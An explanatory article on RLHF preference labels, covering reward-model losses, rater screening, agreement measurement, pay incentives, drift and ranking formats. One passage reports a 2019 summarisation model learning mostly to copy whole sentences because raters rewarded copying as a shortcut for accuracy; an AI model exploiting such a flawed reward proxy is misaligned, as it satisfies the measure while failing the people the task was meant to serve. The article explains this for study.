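# Human preference labels for RLHF: contractor raters, four-way comparisons and how their agreement is measured

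## What preference labels are and why agreement between raters is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of what the models write. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores each behaviour, but nobody knows how to write one for many tasks, such as giving a clear explanation or a good summary. In RLHF, people compare sample outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to two 2011 papers on learning from preferences. Researchers tried it on simulated robots and Atari games before OpenAI applied it to large language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used it to train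 models to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) covered the wide mix of requests that OpenAI's customers submitted.

A preference label records one rater's judgement of a set of responses to one prompt. The raters are paid, and papers also call them labelers, annotators, crowdworkers or contractors. Little of this data is public. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that by 2026 no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Outsiders therefore have to judge the labels largely by the agreement figures that projects choose to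 publish.

### One item from prompt to policy

Stiennon and colleagues print a comparison drawn at random from their data. The prompt is a post on a Reddit forum for pet owners, in which a vet's assistant writes that the usual treatments no longer work on the local fleas. Only a drug called Comfortis still works, but the writer has read of dogs having severe reactions to it and asks what other owners use. The policy, which is the language model in training, produces two summaries of the post. It draws each next word at random from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt yields different responses.

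According to Summary A, fleas are becoming resistant to most products, including Comfortis, and the owner wants something lasting that will not harm the dogs. According to Summary B, nothing has worked, Comfortis is no long-term solution, and the owner would like information about it. Summary A gets a central fact wrong. Summary B also overstates the failure of the treatments, and it omits the owner's worry about harming the dogs. A rater still has to choose between them. Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary in their instructions, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. They asked raters to give the earlier ones more weight but conceded that they had no fixed rule for trading one quality against another.

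The choice becomes one row in a dataset, which records the post, the two summaries and which of them won. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons and used them to train the reward model, a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Training pushes the number for the winning summary above the number for the losing one. The reward model can then score summaries that no rater has read, so a limited set of labels can be used to train a policy on many more responses. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 labels for a reward model, while the policy was trained on two million scored responses.

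In the last step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. The policy does not train on the bare score. For a prompt x and a response y, Stiennon and colleagues used

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability the policy now gives the response, and π₀(y | x) is the probability it gave the response before this training began. The second term penalizes responses that have become far more probable since then, and β sets the size of the penalty. This penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model learned to score. The researchers can then send new responses from the improved policy to the raters and repeat the process.

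Ouyang and colleagues followed the same steps, except that their raters first wrote example answers for the policy to imitate and later ranked four to nine responses to a prompt instead of choosing between two.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A choice between two summaries is not yet a score. To get from one to the other, RLHF borrows a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

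P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Each response has a hidden strength, r. The probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their strengths, which the sigmoid converts to a number between 0 and 1. When the strengths are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either response. As the gap widens, the probability of picking the stronger response approaches 1 but never reaches it. If two raters choose independently according to this formula, it also gives the probability that they agree, which is the probability that both pick A plus the probability that both pick B.

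| r(A) − r(B) | Probability that a rater prefers A | Probability that two raters match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 70% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Stiennon and colleagues chose the zero point so that the summaries written by the original Reddit posters averaged 0.

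Kaufmann and colleagues describe the formula as a model of a noisy rater, whose answers usually follow the underlying strengths but sometimes go against them. On this view, two careful people with the same standards will often disagree about a pair of nearly equal responses, as the second row of the table shows, so a low agreement figure may reflect close pairs rather than bad raters.

The formula also assumes that each response has a single strength that holds for all raters. If six raters in ten always prefer the longer of two answers and four always prefer the shorter, the fitted difference in strength is about 0.4, the same as if all ten each chose the longer answer 60% of the time. No set of scores can represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from the same course, Lambert counts such circular preferences among the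 ways in which real judgements violate the theory behind scalar rewards. He adds that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on framing, and that a single number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste.

### Labels without an answer key

Many labelling tasks have right answers, such as whether a photograph shows a cat, so a project can check its raters against examples it already knows. Preference labels mostly can't be checked this way. In his lecture, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot, and asks which is better; no fact determines the answer. Even where facts do exist, he points out in the textbook chapter, the chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. Users can also want different things. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the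 example of a detailed answer that one user welcomes and another finds too long, in which case there is no single correct preference to recover.

Ziegler and colleagues noted that their comparisons had no "unambiguous ground truth", especially when the responses were similar. The training method made similar responses common, because the responses a rater compared usually came from the same policy.

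Some tasks don't need human raters because a program can check the replies. For example, it can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, or whether a reply is all in lower case as required. Developers can then build preference pairs automatically.

Everywhere else, projects compare raters with one another. They give some items, the overlap set, to more than one rater and measure raw agreement, which is how often two raters return the same label. If raw agreement is no higher than random guessing would produce, there is little sign that the labels depend on the responses. Agreement also helps a project find raters who are careless or click at random, but it is an imprecise check. Ziegler and colleagues found that even honest raters, themselves included, struggled to choose consistently among several flawed summaries, which made bad raters slower to spot. Their labelling contractor,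 Scale AI, tested its workers against benchmark items, but it had picked those items because several trusted raters agreed on them, so the test also relied on agreement.

### Reliability, accuracy and validity

Suppose a café owner hires tasters to choose between two soups for the lunch menu, and she wants the one that customers will come back for. If the tasters mostly pick the same soup, their judgement is reliable. If they pick the soup she would have picked, their judgement is accurate, in the sense that it matches hers. If customers do come back for that soup, their judgement is valid, because it captured what it was meant to capture. A judgement can be reliable and accurate without being valid. For example, tasters who take one spoonful of each soup may all choose the saltier one, and so may the owner when she tries a spoonful, even though customers don't want a whole bowl of it.

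Something close to this happened in the 2019 project, where the summarisation models learned mostly to copy whole sentences. Ziegler and colleagues had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but gave them no instruction to penalise copying, and some raters seem to have looked for copied text as a quick check of accuracy. Raters who share such a shortcut will agree with each other. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the raters thought the resulting summaries were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

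To address this, they trained raters towards the researchers' own judgement and measured how often the two matched. They called this labeler accuracy, but in RLHF it amounts to agreement with a rater whose opinion counts for more. The standard is also less firm than "accuracy" suggests, because researchers disagree among themselves and no rater can match all of them. *How we do things with words* (2019), a guide to the analysis of text in the social sciences, concludes more generally that when there is no objective standard for what a measurement should capture, accuracy against a reference label is better evidence of reliability than of validity.

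Validity is the hardest to establish, and high agreement can hide its absence. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical to act on. A rater who always reads it as informative will label the same item the same way months later, and so will pass any consistency test without measuring what the project intended. Shared habits can likewise lead a whole group of raters to agree on invalid labels. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites findings that crowdworkers flag fewer errors in assertively worded text, and that people lean towards answers with fake references or rich formatting regardless of whether the content is correct.

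Some gaps come from the design of the project. Ouyang and colleagues' raters had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. The researchers prioritized helpfulness in the training labels, but asked raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations because those were what the researchers cared about. Even if raters had agreed perfectly on the training labels, they would have been applying somewhat different priorities from those used in the final evaluations.

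Checking validity therefore requires evidence beyond the raters' own judgements. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of validity. Labels have convergent validity if they correlate with other sound labels of related concepts, and predictive validity if they predict related outcomes. They have discriminant validity if they do not track things they shouldn't, such as the length of a response; participants in the paper's interviews did not report checking for this. Ziegler and colleagues wrote of their own evaluation that having the same pool of raters judge the finished model could show that training had fitted the model to those raters, but not that the raters' judgements captured what mattered.

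Agreement can be low even when the labels are valid. If the people who will use a model want different things, raters who represent them faithfully will disagree. Training those raters to agree makes the labels more consistent but less representative of users.

### Categories, grades and rankings

The definition of agreement depends on the kind of label. When raters pick the better of two responses or the best of four, their labels are unordered categories, so two labels either match or differ. Because the responses appear in arbitrary positions, a rater who picks the second is no closer to agreeing with one who picks the third than with one who picks the fourth.

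Graded preference labels have an order. On a common five-point scale, a rater marks A as much better, A as better, a tie, B as better, or B as much better. Two raters who answer "A better" and "A much better" are one step apart and agree on the winner, while two who answer "A much better" and "B much better" are at opposite ends of the scale. Counting only identical labels as agreement treats both cases as the same disagreement. An early project at Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no tie, so raters had to pick a winner every time. Training usually discards the grade and keeps only the direction, so raters can agree well on what the reward model learns from even when their full labels often differ.

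A full ranking puts all the responses in order. Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, so two raters will rarely give exactly the same ranking, even when their preferences are similar. If one rater ranks the responses A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs. If they had chosen only the best response, the first would have picked A and the second B, and the data would show only that they disagreed.

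Published agreement rates mix these kinds of label, so they can't always be compared directly. Ziegler and colleagues reported in 2019 that they agreed with each other about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four responses. Stiennon and colleagues reported in 2020 that researchers on their project agreed 73% of the time when choosing the better of two. Two people who pick blindly will match a quarter of the time with four responses and half of the time with two, so the higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean that the second group agreed more.

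## How contractors are recruited, rotated and checked

The raters on a preference dataset usually change during the project, with some joining partway through and others leaving after a trial or after months of work. Each rater labels whatever items the project sends, and most items get one label. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one per comparison, because a second label on an old comparison takes as long as a first label on a new one. None of the five projects in this section describes a schedule for moving raters in and out, so "rotation" here means turnover through hiring, quitting and dismissal.

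If 40 raters label 30,000 items and each item gets only one label, the labels cover 2.5% of the possible pairs of rater and item, and no two raters judge the same item. The project then can't tell a careless rater from one who happened to get difficult items. It can only compare raters directly if it pays several of them to judge the same item.

Two of the five projects are the summary projects by Ziegler and colleagues and by Stiennon and colleagues. In the third, *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained a model to answer questions by searching the web and citing what it found. The other two, both from 2022, are InstructGPT, OpenAI's project on customers' requests, and Anthropic's chat assistant, which used the eight-point scale. All five are early, and laboratories may do things differently now.

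### Recruiting and screening

The projects hired through different companies and looked for different things in a rater.

| Project | Hired through | What mainly decided who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Scale AI | Score on hidden test items |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Upwork, Scale, Lionbridge | Speed and agreement with the researchers |
| Nakano and colleagues | Upwork, Surge AI | Work done in a paid trial |
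| InstructGPT | Upwork, Scale AI | A four-part screening test |
| Anthropic's chat assistant | Mechanical Turk, Upwork | Quality of the raters' own writing |

Ziegler and colleagues worked with their raters through Scale AI. Their software sent the company a prompt and four responses, and the company sent back the number of the response a freelancer had picked. The researchers explained the task with short written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves.

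Stiennon and colleagues worked closely with their raters. They first did many comparisons themselves, then hired a few raters and discussed the cases where they disagreed, before writing instructions for a larger group. New raters were paid to train on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Those raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements on a video call.

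This training probably improved the labels. But if researchers teach raters their own standard and keep the ones who learn it, the raters will often agree with them partly because they were selected to. We can therefore infer little from the project's agreement figures about how often people without the training would agree.

Nakano and colleagues asked raters to read an answer and its sources, judge how trustworthy the sources were, and mark how well they supported each claim. Raters then did the same for a second answer before choosing between the two. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, so the dataset's roughly 21,500 comparisons represent some 3,600 hours of work. Most raters had at least an undergraduate degree. Every rater did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Some people dropped out soon after the trial. The project's satisfaction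 surveys drew favourable answers, but they covered only raters who had stayed long enough to complete 32 or more tasks.

The InstructGPT team needed raters who could handle sensitive requests, and it tested candidates in four ways:

- whether they flagged the same text as sensitive as the researchers did
- whether they ranked responses in the same order as the researchers did
- how well they wrote replies to sensitive prompts
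- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about

The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the flagging and the comparisons and an average of 6 out of 7 on the written replies, but these were soft limits and the final choice was subjective. They chose about 40 contractors. They also hired a separate group from the same suppliers without testing them, and its members agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened raters did. The test may have selected people with better judgement on sensitive material, but it does not seem to explain why the raters agreed.

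Anthropic's team invited experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to chat with its models and pick the better reply at each turn. Roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the early data. The researchers read those workers' conversations and kept the people whose writing was varied and sophisticated, rather than selecting for agreement, on the theory that a good writer would also be a good judge. They left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to the raters' intuition. They later found that raters and researchers agreed less often than in OpenAI's projects. Carelessness may explain some of that gap, but some is to be expected when nobody has trained the raters to think like the researchers.

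### Hidden test items

Screening catches people who are bad at the task when they apply. To catch those who become careless later, Scale AI mixed its benchmark items into the ordinary work of Ziegler and colleagues' raters and kept a running estimate of how far it could trust each person. It varied the number of benchmark items based partly on that estimate and dropped people who did badly.

In a simple version of this estimate, a careful rater gets a benchmark item right 90% of the time, someone who clicks at random among four responses gets it right 25% of the time, and Scale initially treats a new freelancer as equally likely to be either. Each right answer multiplies the odds of "careful" by 0.90/0.25, or 3.6. After three right answers the odds are about 47 to 1, a probability of 98%. A wrong answer multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.75, so one mistake at that point lowers the probability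 to 86%. Random clicking takes longer to detect with only two responses, because a random clicker would be right half the time and three right answers would raise the probability of "careful" only to 85%.

Benchmark items are less effective at catching other kinds of bad work. Trusted raters agreed on the answers to these items, so they are probably easier than average, and a rater can do well on them while guessing on close calls. A rater who relies on a shortcut that usually leads to the agreed answer will also pass. Scale picked its benchmark items from responses that the language model wrote before training. At first these looked just like the real items, but as training changed the model's writing, an observant rater could have learned to tell them apart.

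Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy while labels were still coming in, which made quality harder to control. Their system kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for raters. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels could already have gone into the reward model, and the researchers often discovered a fall in quality only after a training run had ended. They concluded that it would be better to collect labels in batches and check each batch before training on it, and Stiennon and colleagues did this.

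Testing raters also costs money that the size of the dataset doesn't reflect. Raters spend time on benchmark items that never reach the reward model, and the project discards the labels of people who fail. Ziegler and colleagues note that for a short training run, this extra work can easily exceed the labelling the run itself needs. A company can spread the cost by reusing reliable raters on several tasks.

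### Shared items

An overlap set, unlike a set of benchmark items, has no answer key. Three of the projects built theirs in quite different ways.

Ziegler and colleagues had five different people answer 5% of their queries. Out of every 100 queries, 95 received one label each and the other five received 25 between them, so about a fifth of all labels came from the shared queries. A run with 60,000 labels would include about 2,500 shared queries. Five people form ten pairs, so each shared query gives ten checks of whether two raters agree. The researchers later drew 100 of the shared queries and had two members of their team label each one, which let them compare themselves with the freelancers.

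In Stiennon and colleagues' project, 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a pool shared with other raters. The researchers used the answers as a rough measure of each rater's work and showed raters where they had disagreed with others. They sometimes labelled comparisons themselves, and they dismissed the weakest raters over the course of the project. However, excluding labels from raters with poor agreement did not improve the reward model.

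Nakano and colleagues completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every rater. This makes any two raters easy to compare, because differences in difficulty can't explain why one scored lower. But at ten minutes each, 100 comparisons take about 17 hours of paid work per rater, which is a lot to spend on someone who may soon leave. The other two designs cover a wider range of items, but a given pair of raters may have few in common. A later section covers the statistical question of how precisely such a set can measure agreement when raters come and go.

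### Pay and incentives

Stiennon and colleagues paid raters by the hour, however many comparisons they completed, as did Nakano and colleagues. Paying per item rewards speed, which encourages shortcuts such as looking only for copied text. Hourly pay removes that reward but gives raters no reason to hurry, which may be why Stiennon and colleagues also set a minimum speed. Nakano and colleagues asked their raters in a survey what shortcuts they had come up with.

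Anthropic's team paid Upwork workers by the hour and Mechanical Turk workers by the conversation. The team found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations with hourly pay, but the Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it. When they pointed out that one kind of model took longer to reply, the team raised the rate for conversations with those models.

None of these arrangements ties pay directly to the quality of the labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, studied how a company might do that. They start with a simple model in which a rater is careful on only some labels. When careful, the rater chooses response A with probability p, the share of the whole population that prefers A, and otherwise chooses either response with equal probability. The company wants to know q, the share of labels that are careful, but it sees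 only the choices.

The usual approach, according to Liu and colleagues, is to compare a rater with an expert. The trouble is that two careful people can want different things. If the expert is also a careful member of the same population, the model implies

P(rater matches expert) = ½ + ½ · q · (2p − 1)²

If 70% of people prefer A on each checked item, a rater who is always careful will match the expert 58% of the time, and one who always flips a coin will match 50%. With 100 checked items, chance moves each figure by about five percentage points, so the company can barely tell the two raters apart. If 90% of people prefer A, the careful rater will match the expert 82% of the time, which makes the difference much easier to detect.

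Liu and colleagues propose self-consistency monitoring, which compares a rater's labels with that same rater's other labels instead of an expert's. In an idealized case, a rater labels carefully with probability q, independently each time, and otherwise picks at random between two options. If careful labels of a repeated item always agree, the probability of a match is ½ + ½ · q². A rater who is always careful scores 100% and one who always picks at random scores 50%, regardless of how divided the population is. Real people are less consistent than that, so the actual advantage over comparison with an expert will be smaller.

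The advantage also depends on careless raters answering at random. A rater with a fixed habit, such as always picking the longer response, will still pass a consistency test, and a rater who remembers the earlier answer can repeat it without thinking again. An expert may catch a bad habit but will also mark down raters whose tastes differ from their own, so project managers who are concerned about both problems need to use both checks.

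The second half of Liu and colleagues' work concerns what to do with the results. They treat the company and the rater as parties to a contract in which the rater decides how much care to take, bears the effort, and knows more about it than the company does. A binary contract pays one of two amounts, such as a bonus for passing a threshold. A linear contract raises pay steadily with the rater's average score on the checks. The researchers ask how much worse off the company is than it would be if it could see the quality of the work directly. With n checked items, each carrying an amount of information I about the rater's care, the loss shrinks in proportion to

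- 1 / √(I · n · log n) for the binary contract
- 1 / (I · n) for the linear contract

Quadrupling the number of checks would cut the loss to a quarter under the linear contract, but only to somewhat less than half under the binary contract. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can shrink the loss at a faster rate than the linear one when raters can choose any level of care. Earlier work assumed a few fixed levels of care, in which case a bonus with a threshold does best. The results describe what happens as the number of checks grows and leave out constant factors, so a company can't use them to decide which contract is better after 20 checks.

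Hourly pay combined with dismissal closely resembles a binary contract, since a rater either keeps the job or loses it. A rater well above the cut-off gains little by taking more care. Pay that rises linearly with measured performance would fix that, but it would also give every rater a reason to score well on whatever the company measures. If the company measures agreement with an expert, raters would do best to guess what the expert would say, even when they prefer the other response.

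### Drift

Even good raters can change their standards over time. After reading hundreds of summaries, a rater may tire of a style that seemed fine in the first week, or start to notice errors that were easy to miss. New instructions can also change raters' standards, and the InstructGPT team revised its instructions throughout the project. These changes matter because old and new labels go into the same reward model, and because researchers use labels from different months to judge whether the policy has improved.

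Ziegler and colleagues had raters score single responses from 1 to 10, and the scores drifted as training changed the policy's responses and the raters adjusted to them. A response that earned a 7 early on might earn only a 5 once better ones had become common. Comparisons avoid some of this drift, because a rater who becomes stricter about everything will usually still prefer the same response. Comparisons do not help if the rater starts to care about different things, for example by giving more weight to accuracy and less to style.

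To check whether raters' preferences changed over time, Stiennon and colleagues included the same type of comparison in most of their batches. Raters compared a summary from the supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries, with one written by the original Reddit poster. Because the two sources stayed the same, a change in how often raters preferred one over the other would probably mean that their preferences had changed. That rate stayed roughly constant, within noise. The comparisons also served as training data for the reward model, so the check added little labeling work.

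A constant rate is some evidence that raters haven't drifted, but it doesn't rule drift out. With 400 such comparisons in each of two batches, a difference of up to about seven percentage points could be chance. Two raters could drift in opposite directions and leave the overall rate unchanged. Raters could also change how they judge something on which the two sources don't differ, which wouldn't affect the rate. The baseline also went through four versions during the project, so rates are comparable only between batches that used the same version.

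Turnover can also change the measured preference rate, even if no rater changes their mind. Suppose the original raters prefer the human-written summary 40% of the time and newcomers prefer it 50% of the time. Once the newcomers do half of the work, the overall rate will have risen to 45%. Calculating the rate separately for people who worked on both batches would show whether their own preferences had changed. When Anthropic's team tested whether weekly updates to its models were helping, it warned that its group of raters had changed over the same period and had probably become better at the task.

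### A small regular team or a large changing one

The InstructGPT researchers kept their team of raters small so that they could talk to them, and many of the raters worked on the task full time. A regular rater learns from feedback and produces enough labels for staff to notice if the rater's standards change. When the workforce is large and changing, many raters leave before staff have learned much about them, and the project has to pay to train and test each replacement.

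Preference data can depend on a few people's tastes even when many raters are hired. Nakano and colleagues hired 56 contractors, 10 through Upwork and 46 through Surge AI, but the five most active supplied about half of the data, counting both the comparisons and the example answers that raters wrote. On average, each of those five contributed about a tenth of the data, and each of the other 51 about 1%. If one of the five chose the longer answer 70% of the time while everyone else was indifferent to length, the longer answer would win 52% of all comparisons. If one of the less active raters had the same habit, it would win 50.2%. A reward model can learn even a slight preference if it is consistent, so it could learn one rater's taste for longer answers.

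The InstructGPT team tested how much the choice of raters mattered. It split its raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels from four, and tested how well the model predicted the choices of the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices of raters whose labels they had not been trained on, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels they had been trained on, so they learned only a little that was specific to their raters. However, the same researchers had chosen and trained all the raters, so the groups were alike in important ways.

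Recruiting from a wider pool is harder. Among the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Hiring 100 more people through the same two companies might not have changed that. Anthropic's team tried general and international workers on Mechanical Turk. Its spot-checks suggested that their data was considerably worse, but the team did not study this systematically. It judged workers largely by how they wrote in conversation, so it could have underrated good judges who wrote plain or imperfect English.

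Using different people for training and evaluation can give some of both advantages. Nakano and colleagues used their instructed raters for the training comparisons. To compare the finished model with popular answers on Reddit, they hired new contractors who had never seen the detailed instructions and gave them only a short description of the task. The researchers were concerned that their own criteria might not match those of ordinary users. The short instructions made it harder to know why a contractor preferred one answer, but the result no longer depended on the people whose preferences had trained the model.

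## Choosing the best of four responses, or ranking them all

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four responses to a prompt and recorded only which one they chose as the best. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues showed raters four to nine responses to a prompt. Raters scored each response from 1 to 7, answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked all the responses. The researchers trained the reward model only on the rankings.

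### Two losses

For a best-of-four choice, Ziegler and colleagues turned the reward model's four scores into probabilities with a softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all four. If the rater picked response b, the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(r_b) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃)) ]

The loss is small when the model gives the rater's choice a high probability. If the four scores start out equal, a training step raises the winner's score and lowers the other three equally, because the label doesn't distinguish between them.

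Ziegler and colleagues printed the formula without the minus sign. Training minimizes the loss, so the printed version would train the reward model to give chosen responses low scores. The error was presumably only in the write-up, since people preferred the trained language model's story continuations to the original's 86% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues broke each ranking into pairs. K responses make K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The loss is the average over all of them:

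loss = −[ 1 / (K(K−1)/2) ] · Σ log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse))

Each term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for one pair. Because the formula divides by the number of pairs, a prompt with nine responses counts no more than a prompt with four.

### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model connects the two tasks by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on until only one remains. The softmax gives the probability of each choice, and with two responses it reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

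Suppose the exponentials of the scores for responses A, B, C and D are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The probability of the ranking A, B, C, D is then

4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 13%

The first factor, 4/10, is the probability that A wins a best-of-four choice, and its negative logarithm is the 2019 loss. A project with full rankings could use the negative logarithm of the whole product as its loss. Ouyang and colleagues trained on the six pairs instead. The product of the six pairwise probabilities is only 9%, because some of the probability goes to circular results, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

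If the Plackett-Luce model is right, both kinds of loss lead to the same scores given enough data, because the model implies that A ranks above B with probability 4/7, as Bradley-Terry does. The scores can differ when the model is wrong.

The softmax loss assumes that adding a response never changes the relative chances of the others being chosen. Near-copies break this assumption, and they are common when all the responses come from one policy. Suppose half of the raters like short answers and half like detailed ones, and the four responses are one short answer and three almost identical detailed ones. The short answer wins half of the time, but each detailed answer wins only a sixth of the time because the raters who like detail split their choices among three. The softmax loss therefore gives the short answer three times the weight of any detailed one, and the reward model predicts that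 75% of raters would prefer it in a direct comparison, when only 50% would. Full rankings avoid the error in this example because half of the raters rank the short answer first and the other half rank it last, so every pair that includes it splits evenly.

### How much one label can hold

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A label with n possible values can hold at most log₂(n) bits.

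| Label | Possible values | Most it can hold | Pairs it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 2 | 1 bit | 1 of 1 |
| Better of two, with three strengths | 6 | 2.58 bits | 1 of 1 |
| Score from 1 to 10 for one response | 10 | 3.32 bits | none by itself |
| Best of four | 4 | 2 bits | 3 of 6 |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | 4.58 bits | 6 of 6 |
| Full ranking of nine | 362,880 | 18.47 bits | 36 of 36 |

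A ranking of four responses holds up to 2.58 bits more than a best-of-four choice, all from the order of the three responses not chosen as best. Some of those bits may be noise. A rater who clicks at random also produces two bits per best-of-four label, but they contain no information about the responses. A rater with no real opinion about the other three responses adds similar noise to the lower places of a ranking.

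Ziegler and colleagues chose four options so that a rater could read the prompt once for several comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also wanted to collect comparisons faster. If a prompt takes two minutes to read and each response takes half a minute, comparing four responses in six separate pairs takes 18 minutes of reading, while showing all four together takes four minutes. If the prompt takes only ten seconds, the reading time falls from seven minutes to just over two, mostly because the rater reads each response once instead of three times. The second case may be closer to InstructGPT, where half of the prompts in the reward model's training data had at most 64 tokens, or about 50 words.

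Showing four responses also let Ziegler and colleagues track progress. They regularly sent raters sets with two responses from the original model and two from the current policy, and counted how often raters chose one of the policy's. Because the labels were still ordinary best-of-four choices, the researchers could add them to the training data.

### Best-of-four choices in Community Alignment

Some recent projects still ask only for the best response. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe Community Alignment, a dataset they collected at Meta from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At each turn of a conversation, a rater picks one preferred response out of four and does not rank the other three. Raters also explain 44% of their choices in writing.

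The dataset is meant to represent people with different values, so not knowing how raters order the other three answers can matter. Imagine ten raters see four answers to a question about grief. Four like a religious answer best, three a secular one and three a purely practical one, and all ten put a gentle compromise second. No rater chooses the compromise as best, so a reward model trained on these choices would give it the lowest score. Full rankings would show that raters prefer it to the religious answer by six to four and to each of the others by seven to three.

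A label also can't show a rater's preference on a point where all four responses are alike. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses independently from a model, only 15% of the sets, on average across models, included a response that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses together, with instructions to represent diverse values, raised the figure to 60%. For the first turn of each conversation in Community Alignment, they therefore had a model write three contrasting responses together and added an ordinary response from Meta's Llama model as the fourth.

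The published size of Community Alignment is 233,319 comparisons, each a choice of one response from four. Splitting each choice into three pairs, with the chosen response against each rejected one, would produce about 700,000 pairs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, did this for 3,144 English choices and obtained 9,432 pairs. The chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5% of the pairs and less agreeable in 15.7%. It was the single most agreeable of the four responses in only 4.8% of the sets. Counting by pairs and counting by sets can give quite different impressions of the same labels, so it helps to check which one a paper used.

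### Six pairs from one ranking

Six pairs from one ranking of four responses are weaker evidence than six pairs from different prompts. If the rater misunderstands the prompt, all six may be wrong. If the rater dislikes bullet points and ranks the only bulleted response last, that dislike decides three of the pairs.

Ouyang and colleagues at first shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset as if they were unrelated. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs, so a single pass through the data could update the model on the same response eight times. The reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned the particular examples at the expense of patterns that would hold for new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step. Accuracy on new comparisons improved considerably, and training took less computation because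 the model processed each response once and reused its score in every pair.

Counting pairs can make a dataset look larger than it is. InstructGPT's reward model had 33,207 training prompts, which could produce about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before ties were removed, depending on how many responses each prompt had. Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 comparisons were mostly separate judgements, so the two totals measure different things.

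Agreement figures have the same problem. Suppose two raters each rank four responses to the same 100 prompts and agree on 73% of the resulting 600 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be 1.8 percentage points. If the raters always agreed on either all six pairs from a prompt or none of them, it would be 4.4 points. The real value is probably in between, so treating the pairs as independent will make the agreement rate look more precise than it is.

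### Ties and circular preferences

A strict ranking forces the rater to put one response above another even when they seem equally good. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by encouraging ties between responses of similar quality. They then dropped the tied pairs before training, so the reward model was never trained directly to give two responses similar scores. Roger Davidson's extension of the Bradley-Terry model can use tied pairs because it adds a tie as a third outcome, which is most likely when the two responses are equally strong.

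Ties can be common when raters are allowed to use them. The MultiPref dataset has four labels for each of its 10,461 response pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26% of the labels were ties, excluding pairs with very long texts. If raters had guessed instead of marking ties, about a quarter of the labels would have been random.

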